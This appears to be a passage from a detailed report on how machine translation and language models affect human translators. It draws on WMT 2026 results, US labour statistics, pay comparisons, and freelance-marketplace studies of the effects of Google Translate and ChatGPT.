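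Researchers also use human translations as references, the texts against which they compare a machine's output. This need is shrinking too. For its 2026 contest, WMT (2026) encouraged post-editing as a way to produce references and planned to have no human references for many language pairs. Kanojia and colleagues built substitute references from machine translations. On 1,363 segments that also had a human translation, they ranked 30 systems by similarity to each kind of reference and compared these rankings with the judges' ranking. The correlation was 0.83 for the machine-made references and 0.82 for the human ones, where 1 would mean an identical order.

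But the substitutes were biased towards GPT-5.5, which had written 23% of them. It came first when Kanojia and colleagues scored all the systems against them, and the bias became clear only because human judges placed it eighth. The judges in the 2026 contest marked more than 561,000 errors, so WMT was relying heavily on people even as it asked for fewer human translations.

### The 2026 contest results

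*Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2024) is subtitled "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet". The subtitle of *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) calls for harder tests, which suggests that the existing ones had become too easy for the best systems.

Kanojia and colleagues recalculated the 2026 results from the judges' scores. Human translation from scratch came first overall. Human post-editing came eighth, behind six machine systems, when every segment counted equally, but second when every document did. The second method gives much more weight to transcripts of spoken videos, where human translators did comparatively well.

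These rankings are only a rough guide, because human translations were available in six of the sixteen language pairs. The substitute references, which Kanojia and colleagues had also entered in the contest, allow an indirect comparison of humans and machines. They scored 5.7 points below human translation from scratch on shared segments, and about 5.3 points below the average of six leading machine systems in the six pairs with human entries. Counting by document, the gaps were 11.3 and about 8.8 points. This puts human translators between half a point and three points out of 100 ahead of the leading systems. The two comparisons do not use exactly the same texts, which could account for a difference that small.

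The same figures give approximate averages for the six leading systems in each language pair, including these:

| Language pair | Average score of six leading systems | Human translation in the contest? |
|---|---|---|
| English to Japanese | 88.5 | Yes |
| Czech to German | 84.6 | Yes |
| English to Ukrainian | 84.6 | No |
| English to Icelandic | 82.5 | Yes |
| English to Armenian | 82.2 | No |
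| English to Russian | 81.6 | No |
| English to Kazakh | 81.5 | No |
| English to Estonian | 80.3 | Yes |
| English to Belarusian | 76.5 | No |
| Chinese to Japanese | 75.6 | Yes |
| English to German | 69.0 | Yes |

The low score for German cannot be compared directly with the score for Kazakh, because the judges and the mix of texts differed between language pairs and the German sample was small. The scores for Armenian and Kazakh suggest that the best systems can now produce useful translations in languages with far less training data than German. But there was no human translation for comparison, so the scores cannot establish whether those systems match a professional translator.

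One of the six leading systems came from the University of Amsterdam. A language model writes a translation and then revises it several times (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026, *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*). Language models then compare the versions in pairs, and the one with the most wins becomes the final translation. This method improves translations by using more computing power on each text, with no additional human translations.

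### Does translation software need new examples every day?

For high-resource languages, Lanier's claim that translation services need millions of new examples every day is hard to reconcile with the later experiments. BLOOM gained almost nothing from pairs beyond the first few thousand, and TranslateGemma used synthetic pairs for its main languages. The annotations that trained its AutoMQM scorer were at least two years old when Google released the model. Even Hawkeye, which learns directly from translations, gets new ones only three times a year. These systems depend on a large stock of past human work, but nothing in the experiments suggests they would fail if the daily supply stopped.

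The case for new human translation is stronger for low-resource languages. For some of the Kazakh, Belarusian and Armenian documents, Kanojia and colleagues found none of the machine translations trustworthy. Google's use of SMOL and GATITOS also suggests that human translations are still useful where models are weak. But developers can reuse these finished collections, so they meet a need for more translation without requiring new translations every day.

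Synthetic data may cover part of this need too. In an experiment described by Gain and colleagues, researchers used a language model to translate English proceedings of the European Parliament into seven low-resource languages. Systems trained only on this output matched or beat some trained on real translations. The method requires a model that already handles the language reasonably well, which is less likely for Ladin or Ligurian, two small languages of Italy that WMT added in 2026. Cultural institutes for both languages were among the partners WMT thanked for supporting its test translations and human evaluation.

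Original writing may sometimes be more useful than translation. Moorkens and colleagues imagine asking a model trained mostly on English to describe a typical breakfast in Urdu. The model might answer in good Urdu but suggest the equivalent of bacon and eggs. Text by Urdu speakers about what they eat would help, whereas more translations of English recipes might make the problem worse.

Lanier's argument is most persuasive for new terms, such as the German name of next year's printer part. Somebody has to choose the name, but the software can then use it without retraining. Under the plan for the 2026 contest, some texts would come with glossaries, and failing to follow the instructions would count as an error. Gain and colleagues report that models translate better with about ten relevant keywords in the prompt, and that adding similar segments from a translation memory often makes them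 outperform strong dedicated systems.

Choosing such terms is new human work of the daily kind that Lanier described, but it takes far fewer than millions of examples.

A proper test of Lanier's claim would give one copy of a model last year's monolingual text and another copy the same text plus last year's human translations. It would then test both on words and names that first appeared that year. Briakou and colleagues varied whether translations were present, and Lin and colleagues varied how many there were, but neither varied how old they were.

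## Have translators lost jobs since 2020?

The official number of jobs for translators and interpreters in the United States fell nearly 6%, from 78,300 in 2023 to 73,900 in 2025. That is a modest fall for a period in which cheap software became able to do much of the work, but the count is too rough to show whether translators fared much worse than interpreters. The best evidence that machine translation reduces the number of jobs for translators comes from a comparison of American cities, which mostly concerns Google Translate in the years before ChatGPT.

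### The American job count

The count comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*, a careers page that the US government revises every year. Slator, a trade news site, gives figures from earlier editions of the page in *Translation and Interpreting Wages in the United States* and later articles.

| Year | Jobs | Self-employed | Employees | Median pay of employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
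| 2020 | 81,000 | – | – | $52,330 |
| 2021 | – | – | 52,200 | $49,110 |
| 2022 | 68,700 | 21% | 54,300 | $53,640 |
| 2023 | 78,300 | 32% | 53,200 | $57,090 |
| 2024 | 75,300 | 27% | 55,000 | $59,440 |
| 2025 | 73,900 | 28% | 53,200 | $60,170 |

The number of employees in 2021 comes directly from the bureau's survey of employers. For later years, it is the total minus the self-employed share, so it is accurate only to within a few hundred.

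Language models cannot account for the largest drop in the table. The total fell by 12,300 between 2020 and 2022, but OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022. The total then rose by 9,600 in 2023, as ChatGPT spread quickly.

Nearly all the change since 2022 is among self-employed translators and interpreters. Their estimated number rose from about 14,400 in 2022 to 25,100 in 2023 and was 20,700 in 2025, while the number of employees stayed between 53,000 and 55,000. A real increase of almost three-quarters in a single year is hard to believe. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates self-employment from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households, which probably include only a few dozen translators and interpreters, so a handful of answers can move the estimate by thousands. The bureau also warns that the survey's 2025 averages are not strictly comparable with earlier years,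 because a government shutdown prevented it from collecting data that October.

The survey of employers is much larger, but it pools about three years of responses, so a sudden change appears only gradually. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* estimates 51,560 employees, with a standard error of 2.7%, or about 1,400 jobs. The bureau also changed its methods after 2018, and *If AI is so good, why are there still so many jobs for translators?* (NPR/Michigan Public, 2024) notes that this makes its figures less reliable for measuring recent growth.

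A separate Census Bureau survey of households found no fall. Data USA's *Interpreters and translators*, which republishes the results, gives 81,854 people in the occupation in 2018 and 82,682 in 2024. The 2024 figure has a margin of error of about 7,000 either way, so the survey could easily miss a fall of the size that the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports.

The decline of 4,400 jobs since 2023 may therefore reflect real losses among freelancers, whom clients can stop hiring without laying anyone off. Or the estimate for 2023 may simply have been too high.

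### Interpreters in the same count

The official total of translator and interpreter jobs fell from 78,300 in 2023 to 73,900 in 2025, but it doesn't show how many jobs translators lost. If translators held half of the jobs in 2023 and the number of interpreters then stayed the same, translators had lost 11% of their jobs by 2025. If the number of interpreters instead grew by 10%, translators had lost 21%.

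Demand for interpreters probably held up better. In 2024, 17% of the jobs were in education and 7% in hospitals, where much of the work is presumably interpreting for parents and patients. The bureau also expects more work for sign language interpreters, because deaf people increasingly make video calls through an interpreter. Bridget Hylak of the American Translators Association told NPR that civil rights law requires bodies such as courts and schools to provide language services, and a court hearing needs an interpreter more often than a translator.

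Translators can also drop out of the employment count while still working in the language industry. Moorkens and colleagues describe a polarised market in which lower-value translation is under threat but technology-related employment in the industry looks healthy. A translator who takes a job managing an agency's translation software is still employed but may no longer be counted as a translator.

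The bureau's growth forecasts have fallen more steadily than its job counts. It predicted growth of 24% in the ten years from 2020. Slator reported that the forecast made from the 2022 figure was 4%, and the bureau has since lowered it to 2%. Growth of 2% from 73,900 would give about 75,400 jobs in 2035, roughly the same as in 2024. The bureau expects most openings to come from replacing people who retire or change occupation.

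These forecasts can be badly wrong. The bureau projected that jobs would rise from 68,200 in 2016 to 80,300 by 2026, according to Slator, and in 2025 the total was still 6,400 short of that. In the edition with the 2024 count, the bureau justified its forecast partly by stating that computers "cannot yet produce work comparable to what human translators do in most cases", a sentence it had also used two editions earlier. That claim is now much harder to defend for written text, since human translators in the 2026 WMT contest scored at most about three points out of 100 higher than the leading systems. The expected demand for interpreters is a better reason to forecast growth.

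### A falling share of American jobs

In 2026, the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reported that translators and interpreters' share of US employment was almost 20% below its peak. This share can fall even if the number of jobs holds steady, as long as total employment grows. The figure excludes freelancers, whom the newspaper expects to have fared worse.

Growth in other jobs contributes to a fall in translators' share of employment. In 2025, the number of translators and interpreters fell by 1.9% while total US employment grew by about 1.3%, so their share fell by about 3%. But the Financial Times also found that their number had fallen markedly in five years. This is hard to reconcile with the bureau's figures for employees, which were almost flat from 2021 to 2025, unless most of the fall had already happened by May 2021, too early for language models to have caused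 it.

The newspaper sees an earlier turning point around 2010, when Google Translate was becoming popular, and older employer surveys support this. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* lists 18,600 employees, the May 2007 edition lists 33,680, and the May 2011 edition lists 47,950. Employment grew by an average of more than 12% a year from 2002 to 2007, 9% a year from 2007 to 2011, and 0.6% a year from 2011 to 2023.

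Including the self-employed, the number of jobs still grew by 49% between 2008 and 2018, so the occupation did not collapse in the first decade of Google Translate. But much of that growth may have come before 2011. The recovery from the 2008 recession also began at about the time Google Translate took off, so the national figures cannot separate the software's effect from the recovery's.

### Is translators' pay above or below average?

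According to the Financial Times, translators' typical pay has for the first time settled below the average for the US economy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, however, gives translators a median of $60,170 for 2025, 18% above the median of $50,980 for all workers. These can both be right, because the first compares translators' pay with an average and the second compares it with a median.

The median is the pay of the person in the middle. The mean, which is what people usually call the average, is total pay divided by the number of people, so a minority of very high earners pulls it up. Translators and interpreters can therefore earn more than the median American worker but less than the mean. The next table shows how much the choice between median and mean matters. The gaps in its second and third rows are approximate because those rows combine two surveys.

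| Translators and interpreters | All US workers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Median, 2025: $60,170 | Median, 2025: $50,980 | +18% |
| Median, 2024: $59,440 | Mean, 2024: $69,878 | −15% |
| Mean of employees, 2024: $64,950 | Mean, 2024: $69,878 | −7% |
| Mean in Census survey, 2024: $47,046 | Mean, 2024: $69,878 | −33% |

The $64,950 mean comes from the bureau's survey of employers, as reported by Slator. The mean for all workers and the much lower mean for translators and interpreters come from the Census survey.

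Part-time work probably explains much of the difference between those two means. The bureau calculates annual figures by multiplying hourly wages by 2,080 hours, or 40 hours a week all year, so $28.58 an hour in 2024 becomes about $59,440 a year. Many translators and interpreters work part-time and earn less than that. The Census figure is based on what people report they actually earned. Neither mean describes freelance translators well, because the bureau excludes the self-employed and the Census figure also includes interpreters.

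The bureau's figures confirm that translators' and interpreters' pay has fallen relative to other workers'. WageDex, a site that analyses the bureau's data, calculates that their median pay rose by 16.1% between May 2019 and May 2025, compared with 24.5% for the median occupation. Consumer prices rose by about a quarter over the same period, so a translator or interpreter on the median wage could buy less in 2025 than in 2019. Their median pay was 25% above the median for all workers in 2016, 7% above in 2021 and 18% above in 2025.

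### Google Translate in 695 local labour markets

Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes, researchers at Oxford, tried to separate the effect of machine translation from other changes affecting the occupation. *Lost in translation* (2025) compares 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released Google Translate as a mobile app. People used it much more in some places than in others. If machine translation reduces demand for translators, the number of translators should have grown more slowly where its use rose faster.

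They measured use by local interest in Google Translate. In simplified form, the comparison is

growth in translator jobs = a + b × growth in Google Translate use + other local factors + error

Here b is the effect they wanted to estimate, and a is the growth expected if use had not changed. Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) gives the estimated reduction in job growth as 0.71. Coconote's *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), an automated summary of a lecture on the study, puts it at about 0.7 percentage points for each 1% increase in use. So if translator employment grew by 5% in one city, expected growth would be about 4.3% in an otherwise similar city where use had risen by 1% more.

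A correlation like this could have other explanations. If translators were leaving a city because of high rents, residents might turn to Google Translate because they could no longer find a translator, and the software would wrongly appear to have caused the departures. Immigration could distort the comparison in the opposite direction. A city with many new arrivals might need more translators and also use Google Translate more, which would hide some of the job losses the software caused.

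Llanos-Paredes and Frey used an instrumental variable to deal with this problem. An instrument is something that changes how much people use Google Translate but cannot otherwise affect translators' jobs. Researchers use it to predict each area's use, then test whether the predicted use, rather than the actual use, goes with slower job growth. If the instrument is unrelated to high rents or a shortage of translators, those factors cannot produce the result. This condition is always the method's weak point because the data cannot fully prove it.

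They also ran placebo regressions, which repeat the analysis where machine translation should have no effect. For example, researchers might replace translators with an occupation that hardly uses foreign languages. If Google Translate seemed to reduce employment in that occupation too, the result would probably reflect some other feature of the area, such as a weak local economy. The link between Google Translate and translator employment held up under both the instrument and the placebo tests.

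Frey estimates in *AI and the Need for Translations and Foreign Language Skills* that about 28,000 more translator jobs would have been created between 2010 and 2023 without widespread machine translation. Nobody was dismissed from these jobs, because they never existed. Adding them to the official 2023 count of 78,300 would give about 106,000, so on this estimate machine translation had made the occupation about a quarter smaller than it would otherwise have been.

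This helps to resolve an apparent disagreement with the June 2024 NPR article, which argued that AI was not destroying jobs for translators and interpreters because those jobs were growing in number. An occupation can grow and still lose work to a machine if it would have grown faster without the machine. Luis von Ahn, the head of the language-learning company Duolingo, told NPR that combining humans and computers had made translation cheaper and so increased demand. That may well be true, but Frey and Llanos-Paredes's result suggests that the extra demand did not make up for the work lost to software.

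They also found that employers' demand for Spanish, Chinese, German, French and Japanese skills, as measured by job advertisements, grew more slowly where people used machine translation more. Frey reports that the effect was weaker in IT and engineering. Most of the advertisements were for jobs such as customer service or sales, so a problem specific to the translation trade could not easily explain the slower growth.

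wxrks, which sells translation software and has a commercial interest in reassuring translators, objects that American translation jobs may have moved abroad instead of disappearing. Offshoring could explain the pattern that Frey and Llanos-Paredes found only if it was more common in places where Google Translate was more popular. That is possible, since companies that trade internationally might both use Google Translate and send translation work abroad.

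The total of 28,000 is less certain than the local pattern. Translators work remotely, so a company in Chicago that switches to Google Translate may take work from a freelancer in rural Vermont, and a comparison of local labour markets would miss that loss. But some of the jobs missing from one city may have gone to another, in which case adding up the local effects overstates the national effect. The figures also include interpreters, although Google Translate could replace very little of their work for most of the period.

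The study also provides little evidence about language models. The local differences it uses come from the spread of Google Translate after 2010, and its data end in 2023, about a year after ChatGPT appeared. Language models might have a larger effect because they translate better, or a smaller one because translators had already lost the easiest work to Google Translate.

Google Translate is in some ways more relevant to the circularity problem than the newer language models, because it learned directly from human translations throughout these years. Frey and Llanos-Paredes's result is therefore good evidence of displacement by a system that clearly depended on translators' work. Language models seem to depend on that work less, and the evidence that they have reduced official job counts is still weak.

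### China and Europe

The number of people working in translation in China has continued to rise, but the value of the industry's output fell in 2025. *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* ("Is AI taking translators' livelihoods?"; Fan Wenyang, 2026) reports a workforce of about 6.867 million, 0.9% more than a year earlier. The figures come from the industry's 2026 report, as quoted by Peng Tianyang, a dean at Beijing International Studies University.

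Peng cautioned against too much pessimism because the output figure excludes technology companies that sell AI translation. Clients may therefore not be spending less on translation overall. This does little to help translators, however, because most of the money that moves from a translation agency to an AI company no longer pays for human work.

The headcount is also hard to interpret. It is more than 90 times the American total, so it must be based on a far broader definition, and it probably includes many people who translate only occasionally. Huxiu's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes several translators who have moved into other work and now translate on the side, including a compliance specialist at a pharmaceutical company. A broad count could still include them.

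Peng's figures on working methods are a better guide to how much human labour each order now requires. Almost 30% of translation tasks in Chinese companies involve no human translator, and about 40% involve post-editing. If post-editing takes half as long as translating from scratch, 100 equal tasks would need the labour that 50 used to need: 30 for the tasks that people still translate from scratch and 20 for post-editing. The number of tasks would have to double to keep the same number of translators fully employed. If post-editing saves only a quarter of the time, as some translators would argue, the number would still have to rise by about two-thirds.

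European labour statistics are even less suited to the question than American ones. Britain's official classification of occupations groups translators with authors and writers. The international classification that EU statistics follow puts them with interpreters and other linguists, inside a broader group that also contains journalists. A large fall in the number of translators could easily go unnoticed under either classification. Staff figures from individual employers, such as Canada's Translation Bureau and the European Commission, are more precise, but they cover few freelancers.

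Job advertisements make international comparison easier. *Not lost in translation*, a study for the OECD, used online vacancies to track demand for language professionals in ten countries between 2015 and 2019. Lightcast, which supplied the data, said in a press release, *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023), that translation apps had not reduced the number of vacancies, and its economist Layla O'Kane concluded that AI was not replacing translators. But the data stopped three years before ChatGPT was released, and vacancies mostly measure demand for employees. An agency can send freelancers less work without advertising fewer jobs.

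### The pandemic, public budgets and offshoring

The pandemic is the most obvious rival explanation for losses between 2020 and 2022. It stopped conferences, business travel and face-to-face meetings, so it probably hurt interpreters more than translators. Huxiu's article describes Anna, whose company in China mainly provided interpreters for medical and car industry conferences. The company's annual income fell from 700,000–800,000 yuan to 300,000–400,000 yuan when the pandemic began.

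Anna's market did not recover as expected in 2023. By then foreign companies were reducing their business in China, and AI translation was improving. The company has since concentrated on medical work, and its income is back to between 600,000 and 700,000 yuan. Much of the earlier loss came before ChatGPT existed, so someone who compared only the company's 2019 and 2023 accounts might wrongly blame AI for all of it.

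The article also describes beginners who cannot get started because the low-paid jobs they used to learn on have become scarce or hardly pay. This loss is easy to miss in official statistics because nobody becomes unemployed when an agency stops giving work to graduates. The number of translators falls only as older ones retire without being replaced.

Public budgets can affect translators' and interpreters' jobs because schools, hospitals and government employ many of them. In the United States, these employers provided roughly 22,700 jobs in 2023 and 21,800 in 2024, though rounding in the published percentages could account for most of the difference. The estimated number of self-employed translators and interpreters fell by about 4,700 in the same year, so cuts to public payrolls do not seem to have caused the overall decline. Budget cuts could have contributed indirectly, since public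 bodies also buy work from freelancers and agencies. Canada's Translation Bureau blamed its falling orders on both changes in government spending and machine translation.

Offshoring is harder to assess. An American agency can easily send a Spanish translation to Mexico or Argentina, where rates are often lower, and the job then leaves the US count even though a human still does it. Machine translation may encourage this by making post-editing seem like work that needs less experience. If so, AI would be one cause of the offshoring, and the two shouldn't be treated as alternative explanations.

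Separate counts of translators and interpreters would help to distinguish the effect of the pandemic from those of machine translation and offshoring. Job losses from the pandemic should have been greatest among interpreters and then eased, while losses from machine translation and offshoring should have been mostly among translators, with no recovery after 2022.

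## What do online freelance marketplaces show about cause and effect?

On online marketplaces such as Upwork and Freelancer.com, clients post jobs and freelancers bid for them. Data from these sites avoid several problems with the national job counts. They list translation separately from interpreting and record the date and usually the price of each job. Demand on these sites also reacts quickly, because freelancers rarely have long contracts. A client satisfied with ChatGPT's translation can decide not to post the next job. For this reason, the Online Labour Observatory's *Has ChatGPT affected online labour demand?* predicts that new tools will affect online work earlier and more strongly than ordinary employment.

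Researchers can compare demand for freelancers before and after a precise date, ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. But demand changes for many other reasons, so they also need to estimate what it would have been without ChatGPT.

### How difference-in-differences works

Suppose a marketplace has 1,000 translation posts in the month before a new AI tool comes out and 900 in the same month a year later. Posts have fallen by 10%, but the marketplace as a whole may have grown or shrunk in the meantime. Researchers therefore choose a comparison group that the tool should not affect, such as video editing. If video editing posts rose from 1,000 to 1,200, translation should have reached 1,200 too, and 900 is 25% below that:

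(900 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (1,200 ÷ 1,000) − 1 = −25%

Researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn this division into a subtraction. The method is called difference-in-differences because it subtracts one change from the other.

Now suppose the researchers had compared translation with bookkeeping, where posts fell from 1,000 to 900. The estimated effect would be zero, even though the fall in translation posts is the same in both comparisons. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed at the same rate without the tool. Researchers can check whether they did so before the tool was introduced, but not whether they would have continued to do so without it.

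### Google Translate in 2016 and ChatGPT in 2022

Yilmaz, Naumovska and Aggarwal, in *AI-Driven Human Task Substitution*, used this method twice on transactions from one large marketplace, with 2016–17 data for Google Translate's move to neural networks and 2022–23 data for the release of ChatGPT. An earlier summary of the Google part, *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?*, reports a considerable drop in transactions for languages that the new system could translate, which implies a comparison with languages it could not. This comparison is attractive because both groups are translators on the same site.

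Google's new system reduced demand for ordinary translation but had no detectable effect on transcreation, the creative adaptation of a text such as an advertising slogan for another culture. ChatGPT reduced demand for both, and by considerably more. In 2017, a translator might sensibly have moved into transcreation to escape machine translation, but the move would have helped only until ChatGPT was released.

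The working paper *AI-Driven Labor Substitution* found that Google's system reduced transactions for individual translators as well as for the whole market. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that translators' earnings also fell, but prices did not change significantly. Translators on the site therefore lost income mainly because they had fewer jobs.

ChatGPT had the larger effect, but the result for Google's system is more relevant to the circularity problem because that system depended more on translators' past work.

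### Translators and web developers after ChatGPT

Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs*, followed freelancers on one large, unnamed platform from May to October 2022 and from January to October 2023. They compared translators with construction designers, who draw up plans for buildings and whose work ChatGPT could hardly do. They matched people with similar experience, prices and ratings, which gave them a sample of 2,276 freelancers across the two groups.

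Relative to the construction designers, translators took on 9.0% fewer translation jobs after ChatGPT's release and earned 29.7% less from them. The two groups had moved in parallel before the release. The gap in jobs was 7% in January 2023 and grew to 13% by September. Two other statistical methods gave smaller falls, of 5% and 6% for jobs and 15% and 24% for earnings.

In the same comparison, web developers got 6.4% more jobs and earned 66.5% more. Qiao and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT made web developers more productive but replaced translators. They then extended the analysis to eleven more occupations. Of all thirteen, ten gained relative to construction design, and photographers had the largest gain in jobs, 24%.

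A text chatbot probably didn't bring photographers so much work within a year. More likely, demand for construction design was falling for some other reason, which made almost every other occupation look good by comparison. If so, web developers may have gained less than the estimate suggests, and translators may have lost more. With photographers as the comparison group instead, translators' jobs would have fallen by roughly 27%.

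Another weakness of the percentages is that they may understate losses. Translators in the full data took on no translation jobs in about four-fifths of the months, and zero has no logarithm. Researchers usually deal with this by adding one to every job count. If Qiao and colleagues did so, the 9% is a fall in "jobs plus one", which would mean about 30% fewer jobs for a translator with the average of 0.43 jobs a month. Their figures for writing also suggest that the method understates losses. Individual writers' jobs fell by 8% on this measure, but the total number of writing jobs that clients filled fell by 24%. Qiao and colleagues could not calculate such a total for translation because the platform limited how much data they could retrieve.

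### When does better AI start to hurt freelancers?

Qiao and colleagues explain the contrast between translators and web developers with a model in which better AI has two opposing effects. It makes each job cheaper for the freelancer to do, and it lets some clients manage without a freelancer. With *n* identical freelancers, the amount of work each one does is

q = [S(a) − (1 − a)c] ÷ [b(n + 1)]

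Here *a* is the share of the tasks in a job that AI can do, and *c* is what the job costs the freelancer without AI. *S(a)* is clients' demand, which shrinks as AI improves, and *b* is how strongly extra supply pushes down the price. Suppose an improvement in AI saves the freelancer $2 per job. If it also lowers what clients are willing to pay by $1, freelancers do more work and make more profit. If it lowers what clients are willing to pay by $3, freelancers do less work and make less profit. Qiao and colleagues use the term "inflection point" for the point where the two amounts are equal.

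The researchers assume that clients leave faster and faster as AI improves, so once an occupation starts losing work to AI, further improvement cannot reverse the loss. They tested this using the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. No occupation that had lost work after the first ChatGPT gained work after GPT-4, and translators' jobs fell by a further 2.5%. But only three of the thirteen occupations had been losing work, so the test had little chance of finding a recovery.

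### Which translation jobs disappeared?

Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, counted job posts instead of following individual freelancers. They sorted more than 3 million posts from another unnamed platform, dated January 2021 to September 2023, into 116 groups by the skills clients asked for. With the help of GPT-4o, they labelled 12 groups as substitutable, meaning that a non-expert using a language model could do the work about equally well. They judged that a language model would greatly speed up an expert in another 59 groups, and used the remaining 45 as the unaffected comparison group.

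Posts for substitutable work fell by 24% relative to the comparison group, where posts rose by 17%. The number of substitutable posts therefore fell by about 11%, since 1.17 × 0.76 is 0.89. Teutloff and colleagues give 7% because they subtracted the percentages instead of multiplying. More than half of the estimated loss is growth that did not happen. The estimate is right only if substitutable work would otherwise have grown as fast as the rest of the platform.

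One check supports a causal interpretation. Teutloff and colleagues tested a false ChatGPT release date of May 2022, using only data from before the real release, and found no effect.

Posts for translation between Western European languages fell by 23%. Less common languages such as Arabic and Hebrew were less affected, which Teutloff and colleagues attribute to language models' better performance in Western languages. Western languages also have a great deal of past human translation, so the pattern fits the half of the loop in which AI displaces translators. But posts for Spanish localisation and translation did not fall significantly, and the researchers advise caution with results for single groups, some of which may already have been changing before ChatGPT.

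Posts for substitutable work fell mainly among jobs that clients expected to take up to three weeks. Those posts fell by 25%, while posts for jobs of 18 weeks or more fell by 6%, too little to distinguish from chance.

### A 50% fall in two years?

The Online Labour Index, which Oxford researchers built to track new posts on major marketplaces, gives a much larger figure. New translation projects fell by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's release, according to the Financial Times. The period is slightly under two years, because data collection ended in September 2024, but it is still longer than in the academic studies. The Online Labour Observatory's *Decoding the Online Labour Index (2016–2024)* reports that changes to the collection software sometimes caused fluctuations, but describes the data on posts as reasonably comparable from 2021 onwards.

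The 50% figure has no comparison group, so it includes any general decline in online freelancing. There seems to have been one. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) report in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* that Upwork posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as posts overall between early 2023 and early 2025, so posts overall were falling too.

In its own comparison, the Online Labour Observatory found that posts for writing and translation together were only about 10% below their average before ChatGPT. Translation alone may have fallen further. The figure also depends on which months are compared, because an average over the whole period after ChatGPT includes the early months, when posts had fallen less.

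Chin and colleagues work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both have an interest in showing that ChatGPT and freelancers can coexist. Their report has recent data but does not estimate cause and effect, and it gives no separate figure for translation. It lists the fifteen types of work whose share of Upwork posts rose most between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, and the fifteen whose share fell most. Translation is on neither list, so its share fell by no more than about 0.09 percentage points. Translation's steepest losses may have been over by then, or the category may already have been too small to lose much more.

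### Writing, programming and design

The marketplace studies also cover other occupations. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu compared posts for work that AI could automate with posts for more manual work. According to *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), their estimates for writing and coding cover the first eight months after ChatGPT's release, and those for image creation cover the period after image generators arrived. Hui, Reshef and Zhou studied freelancers on Upwork and, according to *Upskilling with Generative AI* (2026), found that writers had 2% fewer jobs and 5.2% lower earnings a month.

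| Study and measure | Writing | Programming | Images and design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiao and colleagues: jobs per freelancer | −8% | +6% (web development) | +24% (photography) |
| Demirci and colleagues: posts | −30% | −21% (software and web development) | −17% (image creation) |
| Hui and colleagues: jobs per freelancer | −2% | – | Larger fall than in writing |
| Teutloff and colleagues: posts | −20% (blogs) | Mixed; chatbot development +179% | Mostly in the comparison group |
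| Online Labour Observatory: posts | −10% (with translation) | No clear change | About +5% (creative and multimedia) |

All five studies found a fall in writing work, but the size of the fall varied widely. They disagree on the direction of the change in programming. Qiao and colleagues compared web developers with construction designers and followed only people who were already working on the platform, while Demirci and colleagues counted all posts and compared them with manual work. Either difference could change the result. The finding that translators lost work is more reliable because it appears with different comparison groups and in counts of both posts and completed jobs.

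Programmers' position may also have changed since 2023. Chin and colleagues report that web development's share of Upwork posts fell by almost two percentage points between early 2025 and early 2026. Under the inflection-point model, such a fall would happen once AI became good enough for clients to manage without a developer. But mobile development's share rose by 2.3 points over the same period, so part of the fall may come from clients ordering apps instead of websites.

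### Did the work disappear or move elsewhere?

A drop in translation job posts does not necessarily mean that translators lost work. Clients may have used ChatGPT, but they may also have hired the same freelancers directly to avoid the platform's fee, or gone to an agency.

Traffic to the site that Teutloff and colleagues studied stayed roughly constant, and posts for unaffected work rose, so a general move away from the platforms does not fit their results. Clients leaving the platform could explain the results only if translation clients left in unusual numbers just as ChatGPT came out, while clients for other work stayed, which is possible but unlikely.

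A shortage of freelancers does not explain the fall either. Applicants per substitutable post rose by about 22% relative to unaffected work, almost entirely because a similar number of applicants were competing for fewer posts. Teutloff and colleagues estimated that clients' average budgets fell by 12%, but could not distinguish this from no change. Liu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, also found that demand fell immediately while freelancers left only gradually, so competition for the remaining jobs increased. Total transaction volume in the work they studied fell by 31.5%.

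These results are good evidence that clients wanted less freelance translation, but they cannot show whether clients translated the same texts with AI, gave them to their own employees or stopped translating them. To find out, researchers would need records of what individual clients spend on AI and on people. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) notes that such evidence is still limited.

Counting posts can also understate the loss. If a client who used to order a translation now asks a freelancer to correct ChatGPT's draft, there is still one translation post, but the job may take only half as many hours.

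### Did experience protect translators?

Experienced freelancers do not seem to have fared better. Qiao and colleagues divided translators by how many jobs they had done before ChatGPT's release. Those above the median took on about 14% fewer jobs afterwards, and the rest took on 4% fewer. One explanation they offer is that ChatGPT translates well enough to make experience less of an advantage. Another is that experienced translators anticipated ChatGPT's effect on their work and began to leave.

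Part of this gap probably comes from the comparison itself, because a translator who gets a job every week can lose several a month, while someone who gets two a year has hardly any to lose. Experienced translators also have more regular clients whom they could take off the platform.

Other studies measured experience differently and also found that it didn't protect freelancers. Hui, Reshef and Zhou's working paper, *Short Term Effects of Generative AI Employment* (2023), used measures such as past earnings, ratings and hourly rates. Teutloff and colleagues used the level of experience that clients asked for. Job posts for work that AI can replace fell by 17% for novices, 24% for intermediate freelancers and 26% for veterans, but the differences between these groups could be due to chance. Novices fared worse than experienced freelancers in work where AI assists experts, such as programming.

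### Agency and staff translators

The freelancers in these studies are not typical professional translators. On the platform Qiao and colleagues studied, the average translation job paid about $320, but translators earned an average of only $112 a month from such jobs, counting months without any. Most of them must have had other income. A 30% fall in those earnings is weak evidence about the total income of a translator who gets most of their work from agencies.

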